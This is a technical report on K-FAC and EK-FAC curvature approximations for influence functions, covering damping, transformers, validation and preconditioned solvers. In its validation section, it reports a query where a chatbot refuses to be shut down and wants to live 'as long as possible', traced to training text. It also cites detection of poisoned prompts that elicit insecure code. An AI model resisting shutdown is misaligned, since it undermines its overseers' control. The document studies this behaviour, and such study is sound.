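| | Full block | Two factors |
|---|---|---|
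| Entries | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁸ |
| Memory at four bytes per entry | 18 petabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| Operations to invert | 3 × 10²³ | 4.5 × 10¹² |

The factors still take up about four times as much memory as the layer's own weights. For a square layer, they take up only twice as much.

Each query then requires two matrix multiplications per layer. In this example, they take about as much arithmetic as computing the layer's gradient for 13 sequences of 512 tokens, whereas LiSSA may need thousands of steps that each take about as much computation as a gradient. Inverting the factors takes substantial computation in an optimizer, which has to repeat the inversions as the weights change. Grosse and colleagues call this computation inconsequential for influence functions, because the inverses are computed once and reused for every query.

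### Testing the independence assumption

The independence assumption can change the computed curvature. For a layer with one input and one output, the exact curvature is the average of a²s², while K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of s².

| Two examples, as pairs (a, s) | Exact curvature | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (3, 3) | 41 | 25 |
| (1, 3) and (3, 1) | 9 | 25 |

K-FAC gives the same answer in both cases because it does not account for which activation occurred with which gradient. Without damping, it would overstate this weight's contribution to the influence score by a factor of 1.6 in the first row and understate it by a factor of 2.8 in the second. A product of two numbers can equal 41 or 9, so the Kronecker form itself does not cause this error. EK-FAC avoids it by measuring the average of a²s² directly.

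Such associations are plausible in real networks. Hong and colleagues point out that an input pattern may cause both strong activations and large output gradients, and that a weight whose input is rarely active may also rarely receive a large gradient.

Martens and Grosse expressed the error in terms of third- and fourth-order cumulants, which measure interactions among variables that pairwise covariances do not capture. These cumulants are zero if the activations and gradients follow a joint Gaussian distribution, but they knew of no reason to expect this. On a small digit classifier with four hidden layers of 20 units, the errors across the middle layers added up to 2,894, below the upper bound of 4,135 calculated from the cumulants. This result supports their account of where the error comes from, but it does not show how large the error is relative to the Fisher matrix, since they compared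 the two only visually.

The approximation is exact in a few special cases, which *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) uses to test software. One is a dataset with a single example. Another is a network with only linear layers, trained with squared error, where the output gradients for sampled labels do not depend on the input. This second case does not hold for training labels, because the output gradient then includes the model's error on each input.

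These tests can catch mistakes that are otherwise easy to miss, such as putting the factors in the wrong order. Stacking a gradient by rows, as PyTorch does, reverses the order to S ⊗ A. If the layer is square, a program that uses the wrong order still runs and returns a vector of the right size.

### Damping the factors

The influence score requires the inverse of A ⊗ S + λI. Since λI is itself a Kronecker product, λ(I ⊗ I), this is a sum of two Kronecker products, and the simple inverse rule no longer applies. Martens and Grosse instead add damping to each factor:

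(A + π√λ I) ⊗ (S + (√λ/π) I).

Here π is a positive number that balances the two factors, not the circle constant. The recommended value is the square root of A's average eigenvalue divided by S's average eigenvalue. Multiplying out (A + π√λI) ⊗ (S + (√λ/π)I) gives A ⊗ S + λI plus two unwanted terms, π√λ(I ⊗ S) and (√λ/π)(A ⊗ I).

The unwanted terms can be much larger than λ. Suppose A and S both have eigenvalues of 10 and 0.1, and λ is 0.1. Then π is 1, and each factor receives damping of about 0.32.

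| Eigenvalue of A | Eigenvalue of S | Product | With exact damping | With factored damping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100.1 | 106.4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Factored damping hardly changes the contribution of the steepest direction, but it cuts the contributions of the two middle directions almost fourfold and that of the flattest by about a third. This uneven change can alter the ranking of training examples.

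Exact damping is also possible, because every eigenvalue of A ⊗ S is an eigenvalue of A times an eigenvalue of S. A program can express the gradient in the factors' eigenvectors, divide each entry by the matching product plus λ, and convert the result back. This takes four matrix multiplications per layer instead of two. Martens and Grosse found that factored damping often worked better for training, though the reasons remained "somewhat mysterious" to them. It is less useful for influence functions, because λ is part of the definition of the PBRF, and damping some directions more than others changes the quantity that the score estimates. Grosse and colleagues use exact damping in EK-FAC.

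### The case for ignoring interactions between layers

Let Mᵢ be the columns of the Jacobian that belong to layer i, and let B be the output Hessian. The block of G that links layers i and j is the average of MᵢᵀBMⱼ over training examples. This block is large when changes to the two layers move the network's outputs in similar ways.

The two-weight network from the section on the Gauss-Newton matrix has one weight in each layer. Its G has curvature 2 when both weights rise together and 0 when one rises as the other falls, but the block-diagonal approximation has curvature 1 in both directions. With damping of 0.1, the exact inverse multiplies a component in the zero-curvature direction by 10, while the approximate inverse multiplies it by only 0.91.

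The scores would still rank this network's training examples correctly, because every training gradient lies along the steep direction, so all the scores change by the same factor. This isn't guaranteed for larger networks. With L layers, the true curvature in a direction can be up to L times the block-diagonal estimate if all the layers change the outputs the same way, or zero if their effects cancel.

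Martens and Grosse defend the approximation by examining the inverse of the Fisher matrix rather than the matrix itself. An entry of the inverse reflects how much one weight's gradient helps predict another's when all the other gradients are known. Gradients in the same layer should be the most useful predictors, followed by those in neighbouring layers. On the small digit classifier, the largest entries of the inverse were in the blocks for single layers and pairs of adjacent layers, although the Fisher matrix had no such pattern.

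They also built a version of K-FAC that includes the links between adjacent layers. It approximated the inverse significantly better, even within the blocks for single layers, so discarding these links also makes the blocks that K-FAC keeps less accurate. Influence calculations still generally use the block-diagonal version, which is simpler and splits the influence score into a sum of contributions from each layer. Grosse and colleagues use these contributions to study where in a network a training example has its effect.

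Another argument concerns the number of output classes. Hong and colleagues review theory showing that, in randomly initialised linear models and networks with one hidden layer, the off-diagonal blocks become negligible relative to the diagonal blocks as the number of classes grows. The linear result does not bear on interactions between layers, because a linear model has only one layer and its blocks belong to separate output classes. The theory looks encouraging for language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens, but Hong and colleagues caution that extending it to deeper networks needs more study.

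Cross-entropy training can make the links in G small in absolute terms while they remain just as important relative to the rest of the matrix. According to an older argument, the links fade because they contain the factor p(1 − p), which approaches zero as predictions become confident. In G, however, confident predictions also shrink an example's contribution to the diagonal blocks.

### Estimating curvature across layers

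Yusupov, Cherniuk and Frolov (2026), in *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation*, use Kronecker products to estimate the links that K-FAC discards. They put the gradients of several layers into one vector and reshape it into a roughly square matrix Γ. A singular value decomposition of the average of Γ ⊗ Γ then gives the empirical Fisher matrix exactly as a sum of Kronecker products. They keep the largest terms, which Arnoldi iteration can find without forming the average, and replace the diagonal with its exact value. For a fixed number of terms, memory use grows linearly with the number of parameters.

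The approximation is still coarse. On a network with 8,000 parameters, it explained 42.3% of the true Hessian's squared magnitude (R²) with 16 terms and the exact diagonal, and 17.8% with one term. Some of the error may come from using the empirical Fisher instead of the Hessian.

Yusupov and colleagues then looked for practical effects of these links in four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They compressed pairs of layer types by rounding their weights to four bits or setting half of them to zero. For strongly linked pairs, compressing both types together did more damage than the sum of compressing each alone. If the loss were quadratic, the extra increase in loss from compressing them together would equal the cross-layer term.

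However, they measured damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. If compressing either layer type alone multiplies perplexity by 1.5, compressing both would multiply it by 2.25 even without any interaction in the loss. That is a 125% increase, more than the 100% total of the two separate increases. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of interaction than it first appears, though it suggests that the estimated links are informative.

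The method is not yet a replacement for K-FAC in influence functions. Yusupov and colleagues use it to guide compression, and the simple rule for inverting a Kronecker product does not apply to a sum of Kronecker products with a modified diagonal.

### Using only one factor

Some recent methods save more computation by dropping A or S. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (Quinzan, Munir and colleagues, 2026) does this in code-writing models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. A transformer's multilayer perceptron expands each token's vector and then shrinks it again. The method keeps only the smaller factor, which is A in the expanding layer and S in the shrinking one. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, this would reduce storage 17-fold and the computation for inversion 65-fold.

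They also rescale every example's gradient to length 1 before estimating the factor, so examples with large gradients no longer contribute more to the curvature. They aim to detect batches of prompts that elicit insecure code, using the size of the parameter change each response would cause. The detector reached an AUROC of up to 0.98, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. This shows the simplified scores can separate groups of prompts, but not that they rank individual training examples accurately.

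Du and Su (2026), in *The Newton-Muon Optimizer*, use only the input factor, A, for training. They multiply the gradient by A⁻¹, then set all nonzero singular values of the result to 1 instead of multiplying by S⁻¹. In a GPT-2 training benchmark, their optimizer reached the target loss in 6% fewer steps than Muon, an existing optimizer that sets the singular values to 1 without using A. The technique doesn't work for influence scores, which must be proportional to the gradient, because doubling the gradient would leave the update unchanged.

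### What changes between training and attribution

During optimization the weights keep changing, so Martens and Grosse update A and S with a running average that gradually discounts old batches, and recompute the inverses every 20 steps. Influence functions are computed at fixed weights, so the estimates don't go out of date and a plain average over many examples is better.

The K-FAC optimizer also adjusts the damping λ during training according to how well a quadratic approximation predicts the change in loss. λ starts at 150 and can change every five steps. In an influence calculation, λ has to stay the same for all the training examples in a ranking, because it determines how local an effect the score measures. Influence calculations also don't use momentum, which mixes the previous update into the current one, because separate queries are not successive steps towards a minimum.

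Martens and Grosse also rescale each update using a product with the exact Fisher matrix. In a test on an autoencoder for handwritten digits, the unscaled K-FAC update did not improve the training objective unless damping was very strong. Influence calculations omit this step. A single scaling factor per query would not change the ranking of training examples, and it could not correct curvature errors that differ between directions.

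## Correcting the eigenvalues and adapting to transformers with EK-FAC

K-FAC assumes that a layer's activations are independent of its output gradients, so it computes each eigenvalue of the layer's curvature as the product of an eigenvalue of the activation covariance and an eigenvalue of the gradient covariance. Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the curvature along each one directly from gradients. George, Laurent and colleagues (2018) introduced EK-FAC for training networks in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*. Grosse and colleagues were the first to use it for influence functions.

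### Fitting the approximation in two passes

Let the columns of Q_A and Q_S be the eigenvectors of K-FAC's factors A and S. Every eigenvector of A ⊗ S then has the form u ⊗ w, where u is a column of Q_A and w is a column of Q_S. K-FAC multiplies the eigenvalues of u and w to get the curvature along u ⊗ w. The true curvature is the mean squared component of the layer's pseudo-gradient in that direction, which a program can measure in a second pass over the data:

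1. The first pass estimates A and S from activations and sampled-label gradients, exactly as in K-FAC.
2. The program computes the eigenvectors of both factors and discards their eigenvalues.
3. In the second pass, the program takes each example's pseudo-gradient D, a matrix the same shape as the layer's weights, and rotates it to Q_SᵀDQ_A. It squares every entry and averages the squares over all examples.

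The result is a matrix Λ with one eigenvalue for each weight in the layer.

In the second pass, rotating each token's activations and output gradients before multiplying them gives the same result as rotating the finished gradient, but with less arithmetic. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and 32,768 outputs and a sequence of 512 tokens, it takes about 15 times less.

When training a network, George and colleagues recomputed the eigenvectors only every 50 to 500 updates but re-estimated the eigenvalues on every batch. Influence functions use fixed weights, so the eigenvectors and eigenvalues are each computed only once. George and colleagues also used the training labels in their experiments, which gives the eigenvalues of the empirical Fisher rather than those of G.

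### Rotating, dividing and rotating back

EK-FAC approximates a layer's block of G as QΛQᵀ, where Q is Q_A ⊗ Q_S and Λ now stands for a diagonal matrix of the measured eigenvalues. The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors, so QQᵀ = I and

(QΛQᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = Q(Λ + λI)⁻¹Qᵀ.

The rule for multiplying a Kronecker product by a vector turns this into three steps. For a query gradient V, written as a matrix, the program does the following:

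1. It rotates V into the eigenvectors: V′ = Q_SᵀVQ_A.
2. It divides each entry of V′ by the matching eigenvalue plus λ.
3. It rotates the result V″ back: Q_SV″Q_Aᵀ.

This takes four matrix multiplications per layer, the same as K-FAC with exact damping. Grosse and colleagues print this formula with the transposes reversed, which is correct only if the eigenvectors are the rows of Q_A and Q_S, so the transposes are worth checking before implementing it. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a consistent version.

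### Correct scales along imperfect directions

George and colleagues prove that EK-FAC's eigenvalues bring the approximation as close to G as possible while keeping K-FAC's eigenvectors. They measure the error by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating a matrix does not change this norm, so the squared error is the sum of the squared entries of QᵀGQ − Λ. Because Λ is diagonal, it affects only the diagonal entries of this difference, and EK-FAC makes them all zero. K-FAC's eigenvalues are one possible choice of Λ, so K-FAC can never be closer to G than EK-FAC.

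EK-FAC corrects the scale along each of K-FAC's eigenvectors but doesn't change the eigenvectors themselves. The off-diagonal entries of QᵀGQ therefore remain as error, and they are zero only if those eigenvectors are also eigenvectors of the layer's true curvature.

George and colleagues also warn that a closer matrix does not guarantee a more accurate inverse. The Frobenius norm gives most weight to large eigenvalues, while the IHVP depends heavily on small ones. With damping of 0.1, estimating an eigenvalue of 100 as 90 hardly affects the influence score. Estimating an eigenvalue of 0.01 as 1 is a much smaller error in the norm, but it reduces that direction's contribution tenfold.

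Even slightly wrong directions can cause the second kind of mistake. The curvature along any direction is an average of the true eigenvalues, weighted by the direction's squared overlaps with the true eigenvectors. If a direction has 99% of its weight on an eigenvector with curvature 0.01 and 1% on one with curvature 100, EK-FAC measures a curvature of 1.01, about 100 times that of the flat eigenvector.

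Some evidence suggests that K-FAC's eigenvectors are reasonable. George and colleagues examined 250 parameters of a small digit classifier and found that the gradient's components were far less correlated along these eigenvectors than in the original coordinates. In a second test, on one layer of an autoencoder, they kept the eigenvectors fixed from the start of training. EK-FAC's eigenvalues stayed close to those of the true empirical Fisher, while K-FAC's quickly drifted away. Both networks were small, and the second test compared only the eigenvalues, not the eigenvectors.

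### When tokens share the same weights

A transformer applies the same weights to every token, so a layer's gradient for a sequence is a sum of outer products, one per token, instead of the single outer product that K-FAC assumes.

The labels sampled at different positions are independent, but the T tokens' contributions to the gradient can still be correlated. This is because attention passes information between tokens, so the gradient from one predicted label flows back through many earlier tokens. The sequence's curvature would be T times that of a single token if the contributions were independent with mean zero, and T² times if they were identical. For 512 tokens, these values differ by a factor of 512.

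Grosse and colleagues expect that a single rescaling would not be enough, because directions differ in how correlated they are across tokens. Directions related to grammatical roles may be largely independent across tokens, while those related to a text's topic may be correlated over long distances. Earlier versions of K-FAC for convolutional and recurrent networks handled this problem with extra probabilistic assumptions, but Grosse and colleagues doubt that these hold for transformers.

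They solve part of the problem with the two passes. The first pass fits A and S as if all tokens were independent. The second measures eigenvalues from the gradient summed over all tokens in the sequence, so each eigenvalue includes the effect of correlations between tokens on the curvature along its eigenvector. They acknowledge that this can still miss off-diagonal terms.

A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows what it misses. Let e₁ = (1,0) and e₂ = (0,1), and suppose a sequence has two tokens, which contribute e₁ ⊗ e₁ and e₂ ⊗ e₂ to the pseudo-gradient. Both contributions come from the same sampled label, so they always have the same sign. The true curvature is therefore 2 along their sum and zero in every perpendicular direction. With damping of 1, the exact inverse multiplies the sum by 1/(2 + 1) = 1/3.

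A and S are both half the identity matrix here, so we can take the coordinate axes as their eigenvectors. The mean squared gradient is 1 along both e₁ ⊗ e₁ and e₂ ⊗ e₂, so EK-FAC multiplies each of them, and therefore their sum, by 1/2. The table compares the multipliers for all four directions. For the K-FAC column, we treat the tokens as independent and multiply the product of the factors by the number of tokens.

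| Direction | True curvature | Exact inverse | EK-FAC | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ ⊗ e₁ + e₂ ⊗ e₂ | 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| e₁ ⊗ e₁ − e₂ ⊗ e₂ | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| e₁ ⊗ e₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| e₂ ⊗ e₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

Unlike K-FAC, EK-FAC gets the last two directions right. But it gives the first two the same multiplier, while the exact inverse multiplies the second by three times as much as the first. Choosing different factors would not solve this, because any eigenvector u ⊗ w has rank one when written as a matrix, and the sum is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which has rank two. If the two contributions came from separate labels with independent signs, the curvature along each contribution would be 1 and EK-FAC would be exact.

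### Memory

For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, EK-FAC stores Q_A, Q_S and Λ, which have M², P² and MP entries. Relative to the layer's MP weights, this is

M/P + P/M + 1.

For a square layer, the EK-FAC matrices therefore take up three times as much memory as the weights. A transformer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) typically has one layer that expands each token's vector fourfold and another that shrinks it again, and the matrices for each layer take up 5.25 times as much memory as its weights. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and 32,768 outputs, the weights take up 1.1 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the EK-FAC matrices take up another 5.6 gigabytes.

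For their 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues reduced this by splitting the layer's inputs and outputs into two halves each. They set to zero every entry of A that links the two input halves and every entry of S that links the two output halves, so each half has its own, smaller eigenvector matrix. This halves the storage for eigenvectors and cuts the work of computing them to about a quarter. Λ stays the same size, so the total storage for the example layer falls from 5.25 to about 3.1 times the size of its weights.

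K-FAC already ignores interactions between layers, and the split also ignores some of the curvature within each layer. Grosse and colleagues compared influence scores with and without the split for five queries on an 810-million-parameter model and found only a slight drop in correlation with the full version.

Grosse and colleagues also saved memory by computing influence only for the MLP parameters, treating attention layers, embeddings and normalisation as fixed. MLP parameters make up most of a transformer, and earlier research had located factual knowledge there, but they accept that they probably miss some influence this way.

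### Validation against the PBRF

Retraining a large language model for each test would have taken too much computation, so Grosse and colleagues checked their influence scores against the PBRF. They used five small datasets: two regression tasks, handwritten digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10 they used the convolutional network ResNet-20, and for the others they used multilayer perceptrons with two hidden layers.

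For each dataset, they chose a random test example and computed its influence scores for 500 random training examples. They then optimised the PBRF objective to convergence and calculated the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual changes in test loss. They repeated this with ten test examples and averaged the results. LiSSA ran for as many steps as the dataset had examples.

The experiment on the 810-million-parameter language model followed a similar design, with five queries such as a request for a plan to make paperclips. Grosse and colleagues could not be confident of solving the PBRF objective accurately at this size, so they approximated the solution by running many optimisation steps.

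EK-FAC and LiSSA both correlated more strongly with the PBRF than the gradient dot product did on every task. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA, and it was orders of magnitude faster when computing scores for several queries, even including the time needed to fit it.

The agreement with LiSSA shows that, by this measure, EK-FAC's structural assumptions cause no more error than stopping an iterative solver at a typical point. Both methods could still be far from the exact inverse, because LiSSA's own error may be substantial.

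Grosse and colleagues also compared the sequences that EK-FAC and gradient dot products ranked highest for individual queries, out of 100,000 training sequences. In one query, a chatbot refuses to be shut down and says it wants to live "as long as possible". EK-FAC's top sequence contains the same phrase, in a passage about Spartan warriors, while the top sequence by gradient dot product is a transcript of a craft tutorial. EK-FAC's result looks more plausible, but a shared phrase is weak evidence of influence.

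### Accuracy and speed on a small transformer

Bao and colleagues tested EK-FAC on a small transformer with about 1.6 million parameters in its MLP and attention layers. They ranked 500 training examples for each of ten queries and compared the rankings with those from conjugate gradients.

| Method | Rank correlation | Setup time | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients | reference | none | 15 minutes |
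| LiSSA | 0.52 | none | 75 minutes |
| Arnoldi, 20 eigenvectors | 0.07 | 3.4 hours | 3.9 minutes |
| Gradient dot product | 0.22 | none | 5.8 seconds |
| EK-FAC, MLP only | 0.52 | 1.1 hours | 2.6 seconds |
| EK-FAC, MLP and attention | 0.61 | 1.2 hours | 3.6 seconds |

EK-FAC's setup takes longer than a single run of conjugate gradients, but EK-FAC takes less time in total for five or more queries. For 100 queries, conjugate gradients would take about 25 hours and EK-FAC about 1.3 hours.

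The correlations are less informative than the times. Bao and colleagues ran conjugate gradients on minibatches, which can make the reference scores inaccurate. Their damping also puts LiSSA at an unfair disadvantage. They chose a value of 0.0001 for all the curvature-based methods, but with LiSSA's scale of 0.001, even 10,000 steps add an implicit damping of 0.1, about 1,000 times the intended amount.

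Attention layers held 25% of the parameters and accounted for 14.5% of the total influence. Bao and colleagues conclude that it is reasonable to leave them out of the influence calculation for large models. But omitting them lowered the correlation from 0.61 to 0.52 and saved little time here, so the main reason to omit them is to save memory.

### Choosing the damping

Grosse and colleagues set each layer's damping to 0.1 times the mean of that layer's measured eigenvalues. This mean does not depend on how accurate the eigenvectors are, because rotating a gradient does not change the sum of its squared components.

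This rule adapts to the scale of the loss. For sequences of equal length, averaging the loss over tokens instead of summing it changes the eigenvalues and the damping by the same factor, so the ranking of training examples stays the same. The rule also changes the PBRF slightly, since it penalizes changes to the parameters more strongly in layers with higher average curvature.

The resulting damping can be strong when a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. In the three-direction example from the first section, with eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.01, the rule gives a damping of 3.4. This removes most of the difference between the two flatter directions, which contribute 0.23 and 0.30 to the score, compared with 0.91 and 9.09 when the damping is 0.1.

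Later experiments show that damping can matter a lot, though few of them used EK-FAC. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the LDS on two image classifiers and GPT-2. In one test with conjugate gradients, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. The LDS often rose to a single peak and then fell as damping increased, and the best settings varied between models and datasets.

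*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* varied the damping in EK-FAC from 0.005 to 0.1 on two-layer networks trained on images of digits and clothing. The correlation between the scores from the paper's own method and the results of retraining hardly changed, and the correlation for standard influence scores was only somewhat less stable. This is reassuring, but the range is only 20-fold and the networks are small.

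Wang and colleagues avoided tuning the damping by deriving it from the training run. They used the formula from SOURCE, an attribution method that approximates an example's effect over the course of training. This formula sets the damping to 1/(ηK), where η is the average learning rate and K is the number of training steps. It has the same form as the implicit damping of a truncated LiSSA run, with the training run in place of the solver. A model trained for longer or with a higher learning rate gets less damping because its parameters had more opportunity to move along flat directions.

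None of these experiments tested other multiples of the mean eigenvalue, so they give no direct support for the factor of 0.1.

### Images, diffusion models and vision-language models

A convolutional layer raises the same problem as tokens in a transformer because it applies the same weights at every position in an image. Each input is a small patch of the image, and George and colleagues describe how to build A from these patches. A layer with 3 × 3 patches, 512 input channels and 512 output channels has 4,608 inputs per patch, so EK-FAC would need about 10 times as much memory as the layer itself. For their experiments on CIFAR-10, they used an approximation from Grosse and Martens that treats activations at different positions as uncorrelated, so A needs only one row and column per input channel.

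Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, mostly consist of convolutional and attention layers. They usually learn to predict the noise in an image by minimising squared error, so the two-pass method applies. Sampling a label means adding Gaussian noise to the model's prediction. The main complication is that each training image has many possible losses, one for every noise level and noise pattern. An image's gradient therefore has to be estimated by averaging over random draws, and the sampling error carries into the influence score even if the inverse is exact. Bao and colleagues left diffusion models to future work.

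Vision-language models process image patches as well as words. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, used EK-FAC on versions of Qwen and Gemma trained for image captioning, chest X-ray classification and visual question answering. Image tokens can greatly outnumber text tokens, so factors fitted token by token may mostly reflect the activations of image tokens. The second pass still correctly measures the curvature along the resulting eigenvectors.

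They wanted to find which concepts in a training example account for its influence. They inserted a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as combinations of a few active features, at one layer of the model. They computed influence for the parameters above that layer, then divided each score among the features and the words or image regions where those features were active. In one test on Gemma, removing the 256 most influential features changed 38.3% of the model's answers to questions about images, compared with 8.3% when they chose the 256 features by activation instead.

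That result supports the ranking of features but doesn't test whether the scores predict the effect of removing training examples. Yao and colleagues also found that removing the image from a query could nearly reverse the ranking of training examples (rank correlation as low as −0.80) but changed the ranking of features much less.

### Pretraining followed by fine-tuning

The influence formula assumes a single training objective, but most language models go through pretraining and then fine-tuning. If fine-tuning replaces the output layer, for example to turn a language model into a classifier, the final model cannot compute the pretraining loss. Bao and colleagues extend the formula to trace a fine-tuned model's behaviour back to its pretraining data.

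They assume that fine-tuning minimises its own loss plus a penalty (α/2)‖θ − θₚ‖², which keeps the parameters near their pretrained values θₚ. The derivation has three steps, where Hₚ and H_f are the Hessians of the pretraining and fine-tuning losses:

1. Upweighting a pretraining example z moves the pretrained parameters by −Hₚ⁻¹∇L(z,θₚ) per unit of weight, as in the ordinary formula.
2. At the fine-tuned minimum θ_f, the slopes of the fine-tuning loss and the penalty sum to zero. Differentiating this condition shows that a small movement d of θₚ moves θ_f by α(H_f + αI)⁻¹d.
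3. The chain rule combines the two movements into the effect on a measured quantity f.

Bao and colleagues replace both Hessians with damped Gauss-Newton matrices. The factor α does not affect rankings, so they drop it, and they absorb the α inside the inverse into the damping. With this report's sign convention, the score is

−∇f(θ_f)ᵀ(G_f + λ_fI)⁻¹(Gₚ + λₚI)⁻¹∇L(z,θₚ).

Step 2 also shows that, under the assumption, a fraction α/(σ + α) of the change from pretraining survives in a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature σ. With α = 0.0001, all of the change survives where σ is zero, but only about 1% survives where σ is 0.01.

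Each model needs its own EK-FAC approximation, which doubles the storage. Bao and colleagues apply one inverse to the query gradient and the other to each training gradient. Applying both to the query would take less computation, as with the ordinary score.

To check the assumption that fine-tuning stays near the pretrained parameters, they compared two public models with their fine-tuned versions: BLOOM with BLOOMZ (560 million parameters) and Pythia with Dolly (about 3 billion). Fine-tuning moved the weights by no more than 8% of their original length. With α = 0.0001, the penalty would add 0.018 to BLOOMZ's final training loss of 1.61. These figures show that the weights stayed close, but they don't show that the penalty correctly predicts how much of a change survives fine-tuning.

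They then tested whether the method could find the sentences that state a fact when BLOOMZ answers a question about it. The candidates for each question included the correct sentences, 100 sentences with similar wording, 100 with the same answer and 100 chosen at random. With damping of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸, two-stage influence found the correct sentences more reliably than ordinary influence, a standard keyword search or gradient dot products. At 10⁻⁴, its advantage over ordinary influence and gradient dot products was small.

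Less damping therefore helped here, while more damping helped in the conjugate-gradient test by Wang, Deng and colleagues. The two results need not conflict, because the same λ is weaker damping for a model with larger eigenvalues. This is a reason to set the damping relative to the measured curvature.

Even the best results were far from perfect, and the test is only a rough measure of influence, because a sentence can state a fact without being the reason the model learned it. BLOOMZ also had the correct answer among its top three predictions for only 46% of the questions, so it may not have learned many of the facts being traced.

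## Preconditioned iterations and the role of low-curvature directions

More computation cannot remove EK-FAC's error. Fitting it on more data improves the estimates of its factors and eigenvalues, but the approximation converges to a matrix that still ignores interactions between layers and uses K-FAC's eigenvectors. LiSSA does not impose this structure, so more steps and larger batches bring its answer closer to the exact damped IHVP. However, it can need thousands of steps per query. Wang and colleagues combine the two methods in ASTRA, which starts from EK-FAC's answer and uses EK-FAC as a preconditioner to speed up LiSSA's convergence.

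### The update rule

As before, let A = G + λI and let v be the query gradient. A LiSSA step is xⱼ = xⱼ₋₁ − α(Axⱼ₋₁ − v). The same α applies in every direction, so the steepest direction limits progress in all the others. ASTRA multiplies the bracket by EK-FAC's damped inverse:

xⱼ = xⱼ₋₁ − α(P + λI)⁻¹(Axⱼ₋₁ − v),

where P is the EK-FAC approximation to G. Each step does the following:

1. It computes Axⱼ₋₁ on a fresh minibatch, without forming G.
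2. It subtracts v, which leaves the amount by which xⱼ₋₁ fails to solve the equation.
3. It multiplies this remainder by (P + λI)⁻¹, using EK-FAC's rotations and divisions.
4. It subtracts α times the result from xⱼ₋₁.

The third operation lengthens the step in flat directions and shortens it in steep ones. Ignoring minibatch noise, the updates stop only when Ax = v, whatever P is, so errors in P affect how fast the iteration converges but not the final answer.

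With x₀ = 0 and α = 1, the bracket is −v, so the first step gives x₁ = (P + λI)⁻¹v, which is EK-FAC's IHVP. Wang and colleagues therefore skip this step and start from x₁.

Later steps can remove errors that refitting EK-FAC cannot remove. In the two-token layer from the previous section, the exact inverse multiplies the sum of the two tokens' contributions by 1/3 and their difference by 1, while EK-FAC multiplies both by 1/2. With α = 1, a second step changes the multipliers to 1/4 and 3/4, respectively, and a third to 3/8 and 7/8. After ten steps, both are within 0.1% of the exact values.

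### Ten steps in the three-direction example

Suppose EK-FAC finds the correct eigenvectors in the three-direction example but estimates the eigenvalues as 80, 1.5 and 0.02 instead of 100, 1 and 0.01. The damping is still 0.1. For a direction with true eigenvalue σ and estimated eigenvalue p, each step with α = 1 multiplies the relative error by

1 − (σ + λ)/(p + λ).

These factors are −0.25, 0.31 and 0.08. The table shows each direction's contribution to the magnitude of the score.

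| Steps from zero | Steep direction | Middle direction | Flat direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (EK-FAC) | 0.012 | 0.625 | 8.333 | 8.971 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.820 | 9.028 | 9.857 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.881 | 9.086 | 9.977 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.909 | 9.091 | 10.010 |
| Exact | 0.010 | 0.909 | 9.091 | 10.010 |

The preconditioner reduces the condition number from 910 to 1.8, and after ten preconditioned steps the relative error in every direction is below 1 in 100,000. Without the preconditioner, 5,000 LiSSA steps reached a total of only 9.95. EK-FAC alone understates the score by 10%.

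A step size of 1 works here because the true damped curvature is never more than twice the estimate. If EK-FAC had estimated the eigenvalue in the steepest direction as 40, each step would multiply the error in that direction by about −1.5, and the iteration would diverge.

In a real network, EK-FAC correctly measures the curvature along its own eigenvectors, so the eigenvalues of (P + λI)⁻¹A average 1. Individual eigenvalues, the largest of which limits the step size α, can still be much greater than 1 because EK-FAC uses imperfect eigenvectors and ignores interactions between layers.

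### Tests against retraining

Wang and colleagues tested whether a more accurate IHVP predicts retraining better. They used seven combinations of data and model, five of them with four-layer multilayer perceptrons (MLPs).

| Data | Model | Training examples | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete (regression) | MLP | 896 | 10,000 |
| Parkinsons (regression) | MLP | 5,280 | 10,000 |
| Handwritten digits | MLP | 6,144 | 5,000 |
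| Clothing images | MLP | 6,144 | 5,000 |
| Clothing images, 30% randomly relabelled | MLP | 6,144 | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-9 | 3,072 | 5,000 |
| Wikipedia text | GPT-2 | 4,656 | 1,000 |

For each combination, Vary and colleagues drew 100 random subsets containing half the training data and computed the LDS over about 100 queries. They retrained on each subset with 10 seeds for GPT-2 and 50 or 100 for the other models. They estimated that noise would lower the measured correlation by about 2% for GPT-2 and 3% for an image classifier. ASTRA and EK-FAC used the same damping and covered the same layers, so the comparison isolates the effect of the solver.

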